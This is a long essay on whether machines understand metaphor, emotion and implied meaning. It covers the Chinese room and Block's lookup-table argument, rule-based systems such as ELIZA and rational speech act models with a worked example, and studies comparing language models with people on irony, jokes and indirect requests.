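Searle (1980) made the best-known argument that even flawless answers would not prove understanding, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but we know that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

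Searle argued against strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands a story. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computer programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

He imagines that he is in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they give him a third batch, with rules for choosing symbols to send back. He doesn't know that they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the rules a program. The argument then goes as follows:

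1. Searle does what a computer does when it runs the program, which is to match symbols by their shapes according to rules.
2. He becomes so good at it that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
3. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running a program, even one that gives perfect answers, is not enough for understanding.

Searle also takes as a premise that processes in the human brain cause intentionality, the property by which a thought or a sentence is about something. If a program is never enough for intentionality, brains can't produce it just by running one, and any machine that has it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards people as machines that do. He considers it an empirical question whether something other than neurons could produce intentionality, like whether photosynthesis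 needs chlorophyll.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on where the rules came from. If training had produced them, the man could still follow them without understanding Chinese. Learning that a language model had acquired its skill through training would therefore not change Searle's mind, but other philosophers, such as Fred Dretske, have thought that learning matters a great deal to what a system's states mean.

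### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

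Some people reply that the man would then contain a second subsystem that understands Chinese, alongside the one that understands English. Searle says the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we might have to say that his stomach understands things.

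Searle concludes too quickly that because the man in his Chinese room argument doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside the man does either. Part of a person can have abilities the person lacks, as when someone's immune system distinguishes between viruses he has never heard of. But Searle's critics need a reason besides the system's good answers to credit it with understanding, because the dispute is over whether good answers are enough.

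The story also makes it easy to picture a small rulebook, but LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. A man doing one multiplication per parameter, at one per second, would need nearly 13,000 years to produce a single token. Few of us have reliable intuitions about what a process of that size would or wouldn't understand. Searle could fairly answer that adding more rules about shapes doesn't explain how any of them comes to be about hamburgers.

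The robot reply, from Yale, is that a computer could understand if it were inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. It appeals to grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Searle remarks that anyone who gives this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he knows none of this and goes on matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no understanding, but here too he assumes that if the man inside doesn't know what the camera is pointing at, the robot can't know either.

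There is also a position between Searle and his opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* says that people who reject Searle's view of how understanding is linked to consciousness may hold that a program can create understanding without consciousness. A machine might then understand the comparison to a summer's day, and Jefferson would still be right that it felt nothing.

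### Block's table of conversations

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argues for a more modest conclusion with an even simpler machine. He imagines a large, well-funded team going through all the strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour, a very large but finite number. The team keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

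When the interrogator types a sentence, Block's machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It would pass an hour's oral examination on any sonnet, because its programmers would already have written answers to the examiner's questions. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

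Turing thought that by "an easy contrivance" Jefferson meant something like a machine containing a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He thought a machine that could keep giving satisfactory answers under questioning would be different, but Block's machine is a recording large enough to do this.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences. A conversation of a hundred such sentences would then have 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents say that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. One imaginable machine with that capacity but no intelligence is enough to refute that claim.

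*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. To support that argument, one has to identify a fault in the conversation that the programmers could not have fixed in advance. Block had already considered one possible fault, the machine's inability to discuss the latest news. He replies that a person can be intelligent without following the news, and that the programmers could choose to imitate someone as isolated as Robinson Crusoe.

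If Block is right, behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a machine is intelligent, and we have to ask how it produces its answers. This is much weaker than Searle's conclusion, because it rules out only one kind of inner process. Block imagines Martians who talk as we do although their minds work on different principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also says that if we equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, "the intelligence it exhibits is its own", just as our intelligence is ours and not our parents'. To think about whether a machine has gone beyond its design, then, we can ask whether it worked out the answer or is replaying somebody else's.

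A language model can't be Block's machine, because it has far too few parameters to hold such a table, but it could still resemble that machine in some of its answers. Block suggests a hybrid with a small store of conversations and a bag of tricks. Training on a large part of the internet very probably includes discussions of Shakespeare's sonnet and of Turing's examination, so a model that gives an excellent answer about Mr Pickwick may be repeating Turing. An examiner would do better to ask about a comparison that nobody has discussed.

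### Dennett on degrees of understanding

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), a philosopher who argued with Searle for decades, thought it was a mistake to look for a point at which real understanding begins. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he described what he called competence without comprehension. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without knowing what good this does it, and a calculator adds correctly without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought comprehension was made up of many competences that need little or no comprehension of their own, much as a person who understands English has no single neuron that does. He therefore thought it came in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that people have and cuckoos and calculators lack.

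One of his examples is a small child who says that her daddy is a doctor. She may know that he helps sick people, but not that he had to pass examinations or that some doctors are frauds. It would be odd to say that she understands nothing, or to look for the day on which she begins to understand. People could likewise understand the student who said he was drowning to different degrees. One listener may know only that the word means he has too much work. Another can also foresee that he will resent cheerful advice, and can extend the metaphor by asking whether anyone has thrown him a rope.

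Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, but he denies that a computer has any. He says he understands stories in English, to a lesser degree in French, to a still lesser degree in German, and not at all in Chinese. A computer's understanding, he insists, is zero, not partial like his German. This is reasonable for an adding machine, but it is harder to defend for a machine that can do everything in German that Searle can, and more, because he never says which of the brain's causal powers the machine would lack.

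Block's machine is a problem for Dennett's view because it converses as well as anyone could want just by looking up answers. Dennett's supporters can reply that such a machine could never exist, so anything that converses well must be using a cleverer method. That is a sensible point about actual machines, but Block points out that anyone who requires the cleverer method has already agreed with him that the inner process matters.

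Dennett took a tolerant view of understanding, but he was still wary of imitation. Jones and Bergen borrow his term "counterfeit people" for systems that can pass as human, and his worry that they may devalue human contact as counterfeit coins devalue money.

### A performer without a script

The 19-year-old in Jones and Bergen's test is a character that the model plays. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), suggest thinking of everything a chatbot says as the words of a character. We can then use ordinary words such as "believes" and "wants" for the character, while remembering that the system behind it is very unlike a person.

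They add that the model is less like an actor who has studied a part than like a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't start with one fixed character. At any moment, many characters fit the conversation so far, some more probably than others, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. If an interrogator asks the 19-year-old what upset him last week, the model may answer that his cat died. If we run the same conversation again, it may answer that he failed his driving test. Both answers suit the character, although neither event happened.

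This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's "I'm sad" as a report of sadness, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot understands the part it is playing. An actor with a script can play a heart surgeon without knowing any medicine, but one who has to improvise answers for an audience of surgeons needs to know quite a lot. If a model can improvise a widow whose grief stays believable whatever anyone asks her, it must have picked up something about grief. That might be a working knowledge of how bereaved people think or a very large stock of lines from other widows, and the idea of role play is compatible with both. The comparison also doesn't rule out feeling, since some actors feel the emotions they perform.

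### What evidence would count

Turing asks for answers that stay satisfactory under questioning. An experimenter who agreed with him would give a model a metaphor or a hint, ask what it means, and then ask follow-up questions based on its replies. Dennett could use the same results without needing a pass mark. A model that can explain a metaphor but can't extend it, or can't tell whom it would hurt, understands it less well than one that can do all three.

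Block would want to know how a model produced its answers. If it can interpret a metaphor that nobody has written about, that is indirect evidence that it isn't replaying a stored reply. Researchers can get more direct evidence by tracing the model's internal activity, or by changing that activity and checking whether the answer changes as expected. Block admits that he can't say much about what the right kind of processing would be, so these methods can more easily rule out a lookup table than prove that a model understands.

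What a chatbot says about its own feelings while playing a role is weak evidence. Giving it the same task in several roles would be more informative. If it can do the task as both a teenager and a bishop, the skill probably belongs to the model rather than to one character. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model told to play someone ignorant may perform below its ability.

No test score would persuade Searle that a machine understands. He admits he would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like us over a wide enough range, but he would change his mind if he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He would need evidence that the machine had the relevant causal powers of a brain, and nobody can test for those powers until someone says what they are. Jefferson wanted a sonnet that came from felt emotion, but in the passage Turing quotes,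 he doesn't say how a reader could recognise one.

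## How far did hand-written rules get with metaphor and emotion?

Block wanted to know how a machine arrives at its answers, which is easy to find out when someone wrote every rule by hand. For decades, programmers tried to handle metaphor and emotion with such rules. Some of their programs did surprisingly well on chosen examples, and when one went wrong, a patient reader could usually find the line of code responsible.

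### ELIZA's script

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described his chatbot in enough detail for a reader to work out its replies on paper. ELIZA scans a sentence for keywords, picks the highest-ranked one and tries that keyword's patterns until one fits. Each pattern has a few reply templates. The keywords, patterns and templates form a script, and the best-known script imitates a psychotherapist.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types, "He says I'm depressed much of the time." ELIZA handles this as follows:

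1. It replaces "I'm" with "you're" and looks up the rules for that keyword.
2. Those rules drop "He says" and leave "you are depressed much of the time".
3. A pattern looks for "you are", then any words or none, then "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". It finds "depressed".
4. The first template for this pattern produces "I am sorry to hear you are depressed".

The user's next message includes "I am unhappy", which fits the same pattern, so ELIZA moves on to the second template and asks whether coming here will help her not to be unhappy. Its most perceptive remark is just as mechanical. When she types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword, ELIZA retrieves an earlier sentence it had stored because it contained "my", and asks whether this has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here.

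The third step also shows where the script fails. Because the pattern allows any words after "you are", a user who types "I am not depressed" gets the same condolences. If the student in the first section had typed "I'm drowning", the script would have replied "Is it because you are drowning that you came to me". That is a decent reply to a student speaking figuratively, but ELIZA would also give it to a swimmer who was really drowning, because it cannot tell the two apart.

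Yet Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. He thought the psychiatric setting explained much of this. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The user supplies the knowledge and insight, then credits ELIZA with them, as Lentz accused Richard of doing with Helen.

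Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was the ability "to draw valid conclusions" from what one is told, not the ability to keep talking. If a man says he isn't married and later mentions his wife, a listener might infer that he is divorced or widowed. ELIZA can't make that inference because it discards nearly all of its input.

### A car that drinks

Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist, gave his programs a dictionary that recorded preferences for what each word occurs with. *Preference Semantics, Ill-Formedness, and Metaphor*, by Fass and Wilks, reproduces a simplified version of the entry for "drink", in which the drinker is preferably animate and the thing drunk is preferably a liquid. The programs built every possible reading of a sentence and chose the one that satisfied the most preferences. For example, the object of "interrogate" is preferably human, so in "The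 policeman interrogated the crook" they took "crook" to mean a criminal rather than a shepherd's stick.

"My car drinks gasoline" breaks a preference, because "drink" prefers an animate subject and a car isn't animate. The program still accepts the sentence because no other reading fits better. *met* (Fass, 1991) describes the next step in Wilks's theory, called projection. The method searches a small store of facts about cars for the one most like the sentence. It finds that an internal combustion engine uses liquid, and it replaces "drink" with "use". The output, "my car use gasoline", is roughly right, but it loses the complaint people usually intend, which is that the car uses too much.

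The method cannot detect a metaphor that breaks no preference. Fass discusses "The rock is becoming brittle with age", which may be about a stone or a decrepit professor. "All men are animals" is a plain fact in a biology lecture, but it means something else when a student says it to her roommate after a bad date. James Martin, another computer scientist, objected that systems of this kind try a metaphorical reading only when the literal one fails, and so contain no explicit knowledge of the metaphors people ordinarily use.

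Even a broken preference may not be enough to show which sense of a word is meant. In "That chopper drinks gasoline", another of Fass and Wilks's examples, the chopper could be a helicopter or an axe. Neither is animate, so counting preferences can't decide between them. A person can tell it's a helicopter because axes don't have engines.

### Reasoning inside a pretence

John Barnden's program ATT-Meta begins by taking the metaphor literally. It builds a pretence in which the sentence is true, reasons about what else would be true there, and carries some of the conclusions over to the real situation. Barnden, in *Metaphor, Fiction and Thought*, works through the sentence "One part of Mary was insisting that Mick was adorable":

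1. In the pretence, Mary has a part that is itself a person, and this person insists that Mick is adorable.
2. People usually believe what they claim, so this part of Mary believes it.
3. People usually insist on something when somebody denies it, so there is probably another part of Mary that believes Mick is not adorable.
4. Barnden has supplied a correspondence between the pretence and reality: if a part of someone tends to believe something, the whole person has some tendency to believe it.

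ATT-Meta infers that Mary is inclined to believe that Mick is adorable and also inclined to believe that he isn't. The sentence doesn't mention her doubts. The system infers them from the word "insisting", which doesn't have to correspond to anything specific in Mary's actual mind.

Other correspondences apply to any metaphor and transfer things like emotions, causes and difficulty. Barnden's example is a newspaper sentence about managers who were getting cricks in their necks from talking up to some people and down to others. English speakers commonly describe power as height, but that convention doesn't involve necks. ATT-Meta can still infer that a crick hurts and makes it hard to keep turning one's head. It concludes that the managers are annoyed and find it difficult to continue these conversations. In a limited way, this meets the standard of succeeding on a new case, since Barnden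 didn't have to write a rule connecting necks with management.

However, the program can't discover new analogies. Given "Her apology was a receipt", it could infer a good deal about receipts if someone had supplied the facts, but it would have no specific correspondence between receipts and apologies. Barnden says the ability to do this could readily be added, which seems optimistic because understanding a fresh metaphor mostly consists of finding the correspondence.

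### Emotions from appraisals

ELIZA's script lists a few emotion words but contains nothing about why anyone would feel those emotions. Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins offered an explanation in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). They derived 22 types of emotion from appraisals, which are judgements of how something bears on a person's goals, standards and tastes. They wanted a scheme precise enough for a computer to reason about emotions, without supposing that the computer had any.

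Suppose the student sleeps through his exam because his flatmate forgot a promise to wake him. A program using the scheme would take three facts as input: the student wanted to pass, he missed the exam, and his flatmate broke a promise. Missing the exam frustrates his goal, which gives distress. Breaking a promise violates his standards, which gives reproach towards the flatmate. Distress and reproach over the same event give anger, so the program outputs that he is angry with his flatmate. If he had forgotten to set his own alarm, the same steps would give remorse. The scheme also includes a threshold, so a trivial annoyance may produce no anger.

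This is a sensible explanation of why he is angry, but somebody has to make the appraisals first. The goal and the threat to it are unstated in "I have an exam tomorrow and I'm drowning", and the scheme has no method for inferring them. The scheme also depends on having the right goal. If the student secretly hoped for an excuse to give up his degree, missing the exam might relieve him, but a program told that he wanted to pass would still label him distressed. Whether human emotions arise from appraisals in this way is a separate question.

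### A listener who reasons about the speaker

The rational speech act framework uses probabilities to model Grice's idea that a hearer works out a speaker's intentions. *Formalizing the Pragmatics of Metaphor Understanding* (Kao, Bergen and Goodman, 2014) applies it to sentences such as "John is a shark". The paper's model, which has no special rule for metaphor, consists of an imaginary listener, a speaker who reasons about that listener, and a second listener who reasons about the speaker.

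The **literal listener** believes whatever the words say. If *u* is the category the speaker names, *c* the category John belongs to and *f* his features, such as being scary, then:

L<sub>0</sub>(c, f | u) = P(f | c) if c = u, and 0 otherwise

After hearing "John is a shark", this listener is certain that John is a fish and expects him to be as scary as sharks generally are.

The **speaker** has a goal *g*, which is to tell the listener about one feature. She prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the truth about that feature, and it doesn't matter to her what else he would believe:

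S<sub>1</sub>(u | g, f) ∝ [the probability that L<sub>0</sub> gives to the true value of the goal feature after hearing u]<sup>λ</sup>

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we calculate the value for each possible utterance and divide it by the sum of those values. The number λ is the speaker's rationality, and the higher it is, the more reliably she chooses the most informative words.

The **pragmatic listener** starts with what he already believes about John, then asks how likely the speaker would be to use these words in each possible case. If he doesn't know her goal, he averages over the goals she might have:

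L<sub>1</sub>(c, f | u) ∝ P(c) × P(f | c) × Σ<sub>g</sub> P(g) S<sub>1</sub>(u | g, f)

### "John is a shark", step by step

In this invented example, the listener starts out 99 per cent sure that John is a man and allows a 1 per cent chance that he is a shark. The listener thinks that 90 per cent of sharks and 20 per cent of men are scary. The speaker can say "John is a shark" or "John is a man". Both speaker and listener know that the question is whether John is scary. The value of λ is 1.

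The listener's initial belief that John is scary is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.207, or about 0.21.

If John is scary, "shark" would make the literal listener 0.9 sure that John is scary, and "man" would make the listener only 0.2 sure. The speaker therefore says "shark" with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.818. If John isn't scary, "shark" would make the listener 0.1 sure that John isn't scary, and "man" would make the listener 0.8 sure, so the speaker says "shark" with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.111.

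The pragmatic listener multiplies his initial belief in each possibility by the chance that the speaker would say "shark" if it were true. He then divides each product by their total, 0.2575.

| John is | Belief before | Chance of "shark" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a scary man | 0.198 | 0.818 | 0.1620 | 0.629 |
| a man who isn't scary | 0.792 | 0.111 | 0.0880 | 0.342 |
| a scary shark | 0.009 | 0.818 | 0.0074 | 0.029 |
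| a shark that isn't scary | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.0001 | 0.000 |

The two rows where John is scary add up to 0.658, so the listener's belief that John is scary has risen from 0.21 to 0.66. The two rows where John is a man add up to 0.971, so the listener is still 97 per cent sure that he is a man. The listener has learned something probably true from a false statement.

With λ at 3, the value Kao and colleagues fitted to their data, the belief that John is scary would rise to 0.99. It would rise less if the listener were unsure of the speaker's goal.

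### What the modellers had to supply

Kao and colleagues tested the model on 32 animals. They asked 100 people for the first adjective that each animal brought to mind, and kept the three most popular, after removing colours and synonyms. For sharks these were scary, dangerous and mean. Another 60 people estimated how likely each animal was to have each combination of its three features, and how likely a man was to have the same combination. Finally, 49 people read short conversations in which someone called a man one of the animals, such as a shark, or described him literally. They then judged which features the man had.

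The correlation between the model's judgements and people's was 0.6 over 192 items, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A simpler statistical formula using the same information about features and questions reached 0.45. People's own ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, so the model left a fair amount unexplained. It did capture an effect of context: people were more confident that "He is a shark" meant he was scary after the question "Is he scary?" than after "What is he like?"

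The model's largest error was on "He is an ant". The features listed for an ant were small, strong and busy, and the model calculated that the man was likely to be strong, but people didn't think this was likely. Kao and colleagues suggested that a speaker who wanted to say he was strong would have called him an ox. When they added "He is an ox" as an alternative, the model gave a lower probability that he was strong. They couldn't do this for every animal, because the animals had different lists of features.

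The model can only interpret a metaphor using the features on its list. The list for foxes was sly, smart and pretty, so if someone asks whether John is loyal and hears that he is a fox, the model can't give an answer about loyalty. *Pragmatics of Metaphor Revisited* (Mayn and Demberg, 2022) presents a later version for such cases. It predicts that the hearer will conclude John is disloyal, because foxes are strikingly far from loyal.

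The features may also already contain part of the metaphor. McGregor, Purver and Wiggins discuss the sentence "Bill is a bulldozer" in *Metaphor, Meaning, Computers and Consciousness*. We understand that Bill is aggressive and inconsiderate, but a bulldozer can't literally be either. If a modeller listed "aggressive" as a feature of bulldozers, the calculation would work, but the modeller would have done the most interesting part. Listing "sly" for a fox or "wise" for an owl may have the same problem.

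### Irony and help from language models

The basic framework can't handle irony. If someone says "The weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the literal listener assigns zero probability to terrible weather, and further reasoning about the speaker can't raise it. A 2015 version solved this by adding the speaker's feelings, such as annoyance, to the calculation. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) instead added the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech, irony or exaggeration.

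For each strategy, a function scores how well a meaning fits the words, from 0 to 1. Under irony, the word "amazing" can fit the meaning "terrible". The program works out what a pragmatic listener would believe under each strategy, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each strategy is. If the listener in the blizzard considers irony nine times as likely as sincerity, he ends up about 90% sure that the speaker means the weather is terrible.

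This version came slightly closer to people's judgements than the one based on feelings for ironic remarks about the weather, but did slightly worse for exaggerated prices. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues wrote the rules for prices by hand, but for the weather they trained a small neural network on people's answers. They left metaphor for future work.

They also combined the method with language models. In one of their stories, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, gave a probability of 0.99 to the literal meaning, that the pupil is smart. In the combined system, Mistral estimated how likely each strategy was and what the remark would mean under it. Llama-3.1-8B wrote alternative remarks the speaker might have made.

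On 25 ironic stories, the average probability of the correct meaning rose from 0.48 for Mistral alone to more than 0.8. On 25 literal stories, it fell from 0.95 to 0.77 in the version that did best overall, because Mistral often treated literal remarks as possibly ironic. The reasoning about speakers contributed little. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the estimates of which meanings were likely in the situation, most of the pragmatic listener's advantage disappeared. The improvement on irony came mainly from asking explicitly whether the speaker was being ironic.

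### Reading the rules

The great advantage of hand-built systems is that we can check why they gave an answer and predict what would change it. Suppose the listener in the shark example is at an aquarium and thinks John is equally likely to be a man or a shark. Replacing the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.5 each makes him 75 per cent sure that John is a shark. We can confirm this with a pocket calculator, but we can't do the same when Mistral labels a sincere speaker as possibly ironic.

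Someone who calls John a shark may mean that he can never sit still, since people commonly believe that sharks die if they stop swimming. A hearer who knows of this belief may understand at once. Kao and colleagues' model can't produce this reading however its parameters are set, because its list of shark features contains only "scary", "dangerous" and "mean". Someone would first have to think of restlessness and add it to the list.

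## Do language models grasp what a speaker implies?

Developers don't give a language model a list of features for sharks or a rule for recognising a hint, so researchers have to test which implied meanings it can recover. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested seven models with multiple-choice questions designed for people.

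### A full bag of garbage

In one item, a man named Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage. "Are you going out?" she asks. The test-taker has to decide what she might be trying to convey:

| Answer | Type |
|---|---|
| She wants Nate to take the garbage out. | Intended meaning |
| She wants to know Nate's plans. | Literal meaning |
| She wants Nate to bring his friends over. | Distractor |
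| She wants Nate to spend more time with the family. | Distractor |

Her question is literally about his plans. But she can see that Nate is on his way out, so she probably wants something else. She points at the bag to show him what the question is about. Full bags have to go outside, and Nate is going there anyway. He has to infer the request, because her words don't mention garbage or ask him to do anything. The last answer would be quite a good one if she had pointed at a table laid for dinner, because the same question might well have been a complaint that he was never at home.

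The test had 20 to 40 items for each of seven phenomena: indirect requests like this one, lies, irony, replies that break one of Grice's maxims, metaphors, jokes without their punchlines, and pairs of sentences that might or might not form a coherent story. The answers of 374 people served as the human baseline.

The smallest models, all with well under a billion parameters, did no better than guessing. The largest beat chance on nearly everything and sometimes came close to human performance. When the best of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, got an item wrong, it usually chose the literal answer, as people do but more often, and rarely chose the other distractors.

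The models were weakest on jokes, irony and broken conversational maxims. Even text-davinci-002 picked the right punchline only 55 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues note that in all three the speaker does something the listener doesn't expect, and suggest that the models may not have learned those expectations. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) also found that models' scores varied by task and remained below human level.

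### The $10,000 kettle

A model can miss an implied meaning because it lacks a relevant fact or fails to use one it has. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations using prices. If Bob says his new kettle cost $10,000, he means it cost too much. To understand him, a listener must know roughly what kettles cost and how people feel about overpaying. Listeners also tend to take "$50" to mean about $50, but "$48" to mean exactly $48.

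Tsvilodub and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro remarks like Bob's about a kettle, a watch or a laptop, and asked how likely various prices were to be the true one. They also asked the models how likely each price was before anyone had said anything. The table shows how closely both sets of estimates correlate with people's answers from a 2014 study.

| Model | Knowledge of prices | Interpretation of remarks |
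|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.37 |

The models had learned what kettles cost but interpreted the remarks too literally. They also favoured an exact reading for "$50" over "$48", the reverse of what is expected for round numbers. In another experiment, the models were given both the true price and what the buyer had said. People thought a buyer who exaggerated was more likely to find the item expensive than one who stated the actual price. GPT-4o-mini mostly treated the two buyers alike, and Claude judged the one who exaggerated less likely to find the item expensive.

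Tsvilodub and colleagues then put each model's estimates about prices and feelings into the rational speech act framework, the probability calculation that the previous section applied to "John is a shark". The results correlated above 0.9 with people's answers, so the models apparently had the necessary information but didn't use it. Part of that agreement comes from two settings fitted to the human data. The models may also have been bad at expressing probabilities as numbers, since GPT-4o-mini rated too many prices as likely and Gemini favoured the ends of the scale. That could lower a correlation, but it wouldn't explain why the models interpreted round numbers in the opposite way to people.

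### Jokes from two sitcoms

Some newer models do far better on questions like Nate's. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. They turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning in the models that normally use it. Some of the questions come from the collection Hu and colleagues used, with names, idioms and cultural references replaced in the Chinese versions. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 100 per cent on the jokes from that collection in both languages.

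A harder part of the test uses dialogue from the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese sitcom *My Own Swordsman*. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions. The table shows the percentage that they and three of the models answered correctly. Guessing would score 20 per cent on jokes and 25 per cent on the rest.

| | Jokes, English | Irony, English | Maxims, English | Jokes, Chinese | Irony, Chinese | Maxims, Chinese |
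|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 | 67 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the native speakers in five columns and came within a point of them in the sixth. These differences are small, since each column has only 20 questions and one question is worth five percentage points. The ten people in each group were all students at Cambridge. The differences between models are much larger. Llama-3.3-70B did worse than guessing on the Chinese jokes, so something about the wrong endings must have led it to pick them.

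Averages across all eight models obscure differences in how they perform in English and Chinese. Over the whole test, the four models from Chinese developers scored 67 per cent in English and 71 per cent in Chinese, while the other four scored 66 per cent in English and 56 per cent in Chinese. Gemini-3.5-Flash, one of those four, scored about 93 per cent in both languages, so the lower Chinese average came from the three Llama models. Cao and colleagues think training data may be the reason, since only about 8 per cent of Llama 3's training mixture was multilingual. Someone who tested Llama-3.3-70B only in English would therefore overestimate how well it understands implied meaning in Chinese.

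When the models misunderstood the sitcom dialogue, they were more likely than people to have taken it literally. On Chinese irony, literal readings made up 76 per cent of the models' errors and 15 per cent of people's, although the people made only about 20 errors in total.

At least one recent model therefore does not show the failures on jokes and irony that Hu and colleagues reported, but not every recent model does well. Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model from 2026, averaged 45 per cent on the English questions, even though many of them had only two possible answers.

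### What does a right answer prove?

The correct answer about Nate is the only one of the four that contains the word "garbage". A model could choose it by matching words in the story, without working out anything about his wife. Well-chosen wrong answers make this trick less reliable across a whole test, but they can't rule it out for any one item.

Hu and colleagues put the words or sentences of each story in random order to see how much the models relied on more than individual words. The three best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. This is a reason to doubt that the models were following the events. But people might also do well, since anyone who reads "garbage", "wife", "points" and "full" can probably guess the rest. Hu and colleagues didn't test people on the scrambled stories.

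They also removed the stories and asked only about the speaker's remark. Both models and people then did worse, most of all on irony. We can tell that a father's "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is ironic only if we know his children are fighting in the back seat. So the models were using the story, even if they didn't need its words in order.

A model might also have seen the answers in training. Cao and colleagues took their scenes from transcripts of *The Big Bang Theory* on the web. They replaced the characters' names and shortened the scenes to make them harder to recognise, but they kept the wording of the dialogue, and the correct ending for each joke is the original punchline. In one, a man who has just broken up with his girlfriend asks what the bright side is, and his friend replies, "Only nine more months to Comic-Con." A model that had memorised the script could choose this line without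 understanding why it is funny. This might partly explain why Gemini-3.5-Flash did better on the jokes than people, some of whom presumably preferred another ending.

In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of contamination in a collection of 258 psychological experiments. They showed models the materials and asked for the title of the published paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 titles correctly, but it didn't match people's answers significantly better on the studies it recognised more closely. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model may remember a question and its answer without remembering the paper's title.

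Removing the answer choices gives a better test of whether a model can find an implied meaning. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, did this with a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites, and the other guesses the number. If the scale runs from hot (0) to cold (100) and the number is 70, the clue might be "early winter". The guesser has to consider why the first player chose that clue and not "refrigerator", which would suggest something colder.

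The study used 100 such problems, 13 models and 708 people. As listeners, the largest models guessed about as accurately as people, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Writing clues was harder for the models. For the number 60 on a scale from short to long, people guessed 84 on average from Qwen3-32B's clue, "jeans", and 59 from a person's clue, "Hollywood movie".

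When people were the listeners, they missed the number by an average of 15.5 points with clues that Qwen3-32B wrote directly, and by 9.0 points with human clues. The human clues had an advantage because Qiu and colleagues had kept the best of several for each problem. When Qwen3-32B was similarly able to select, by reasoning about each clue, producing 32 candidates and choosing among them with the rational speech act framework, people missed by 11.6 points.

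The result reversed when Qwen3-32B itself was the listener. It missed by 6.8 points with the clues it had selected and by 9.9 with the human ones. If the researchers had relied on the model as judge, they would have concluded that it gave better clues than people did.

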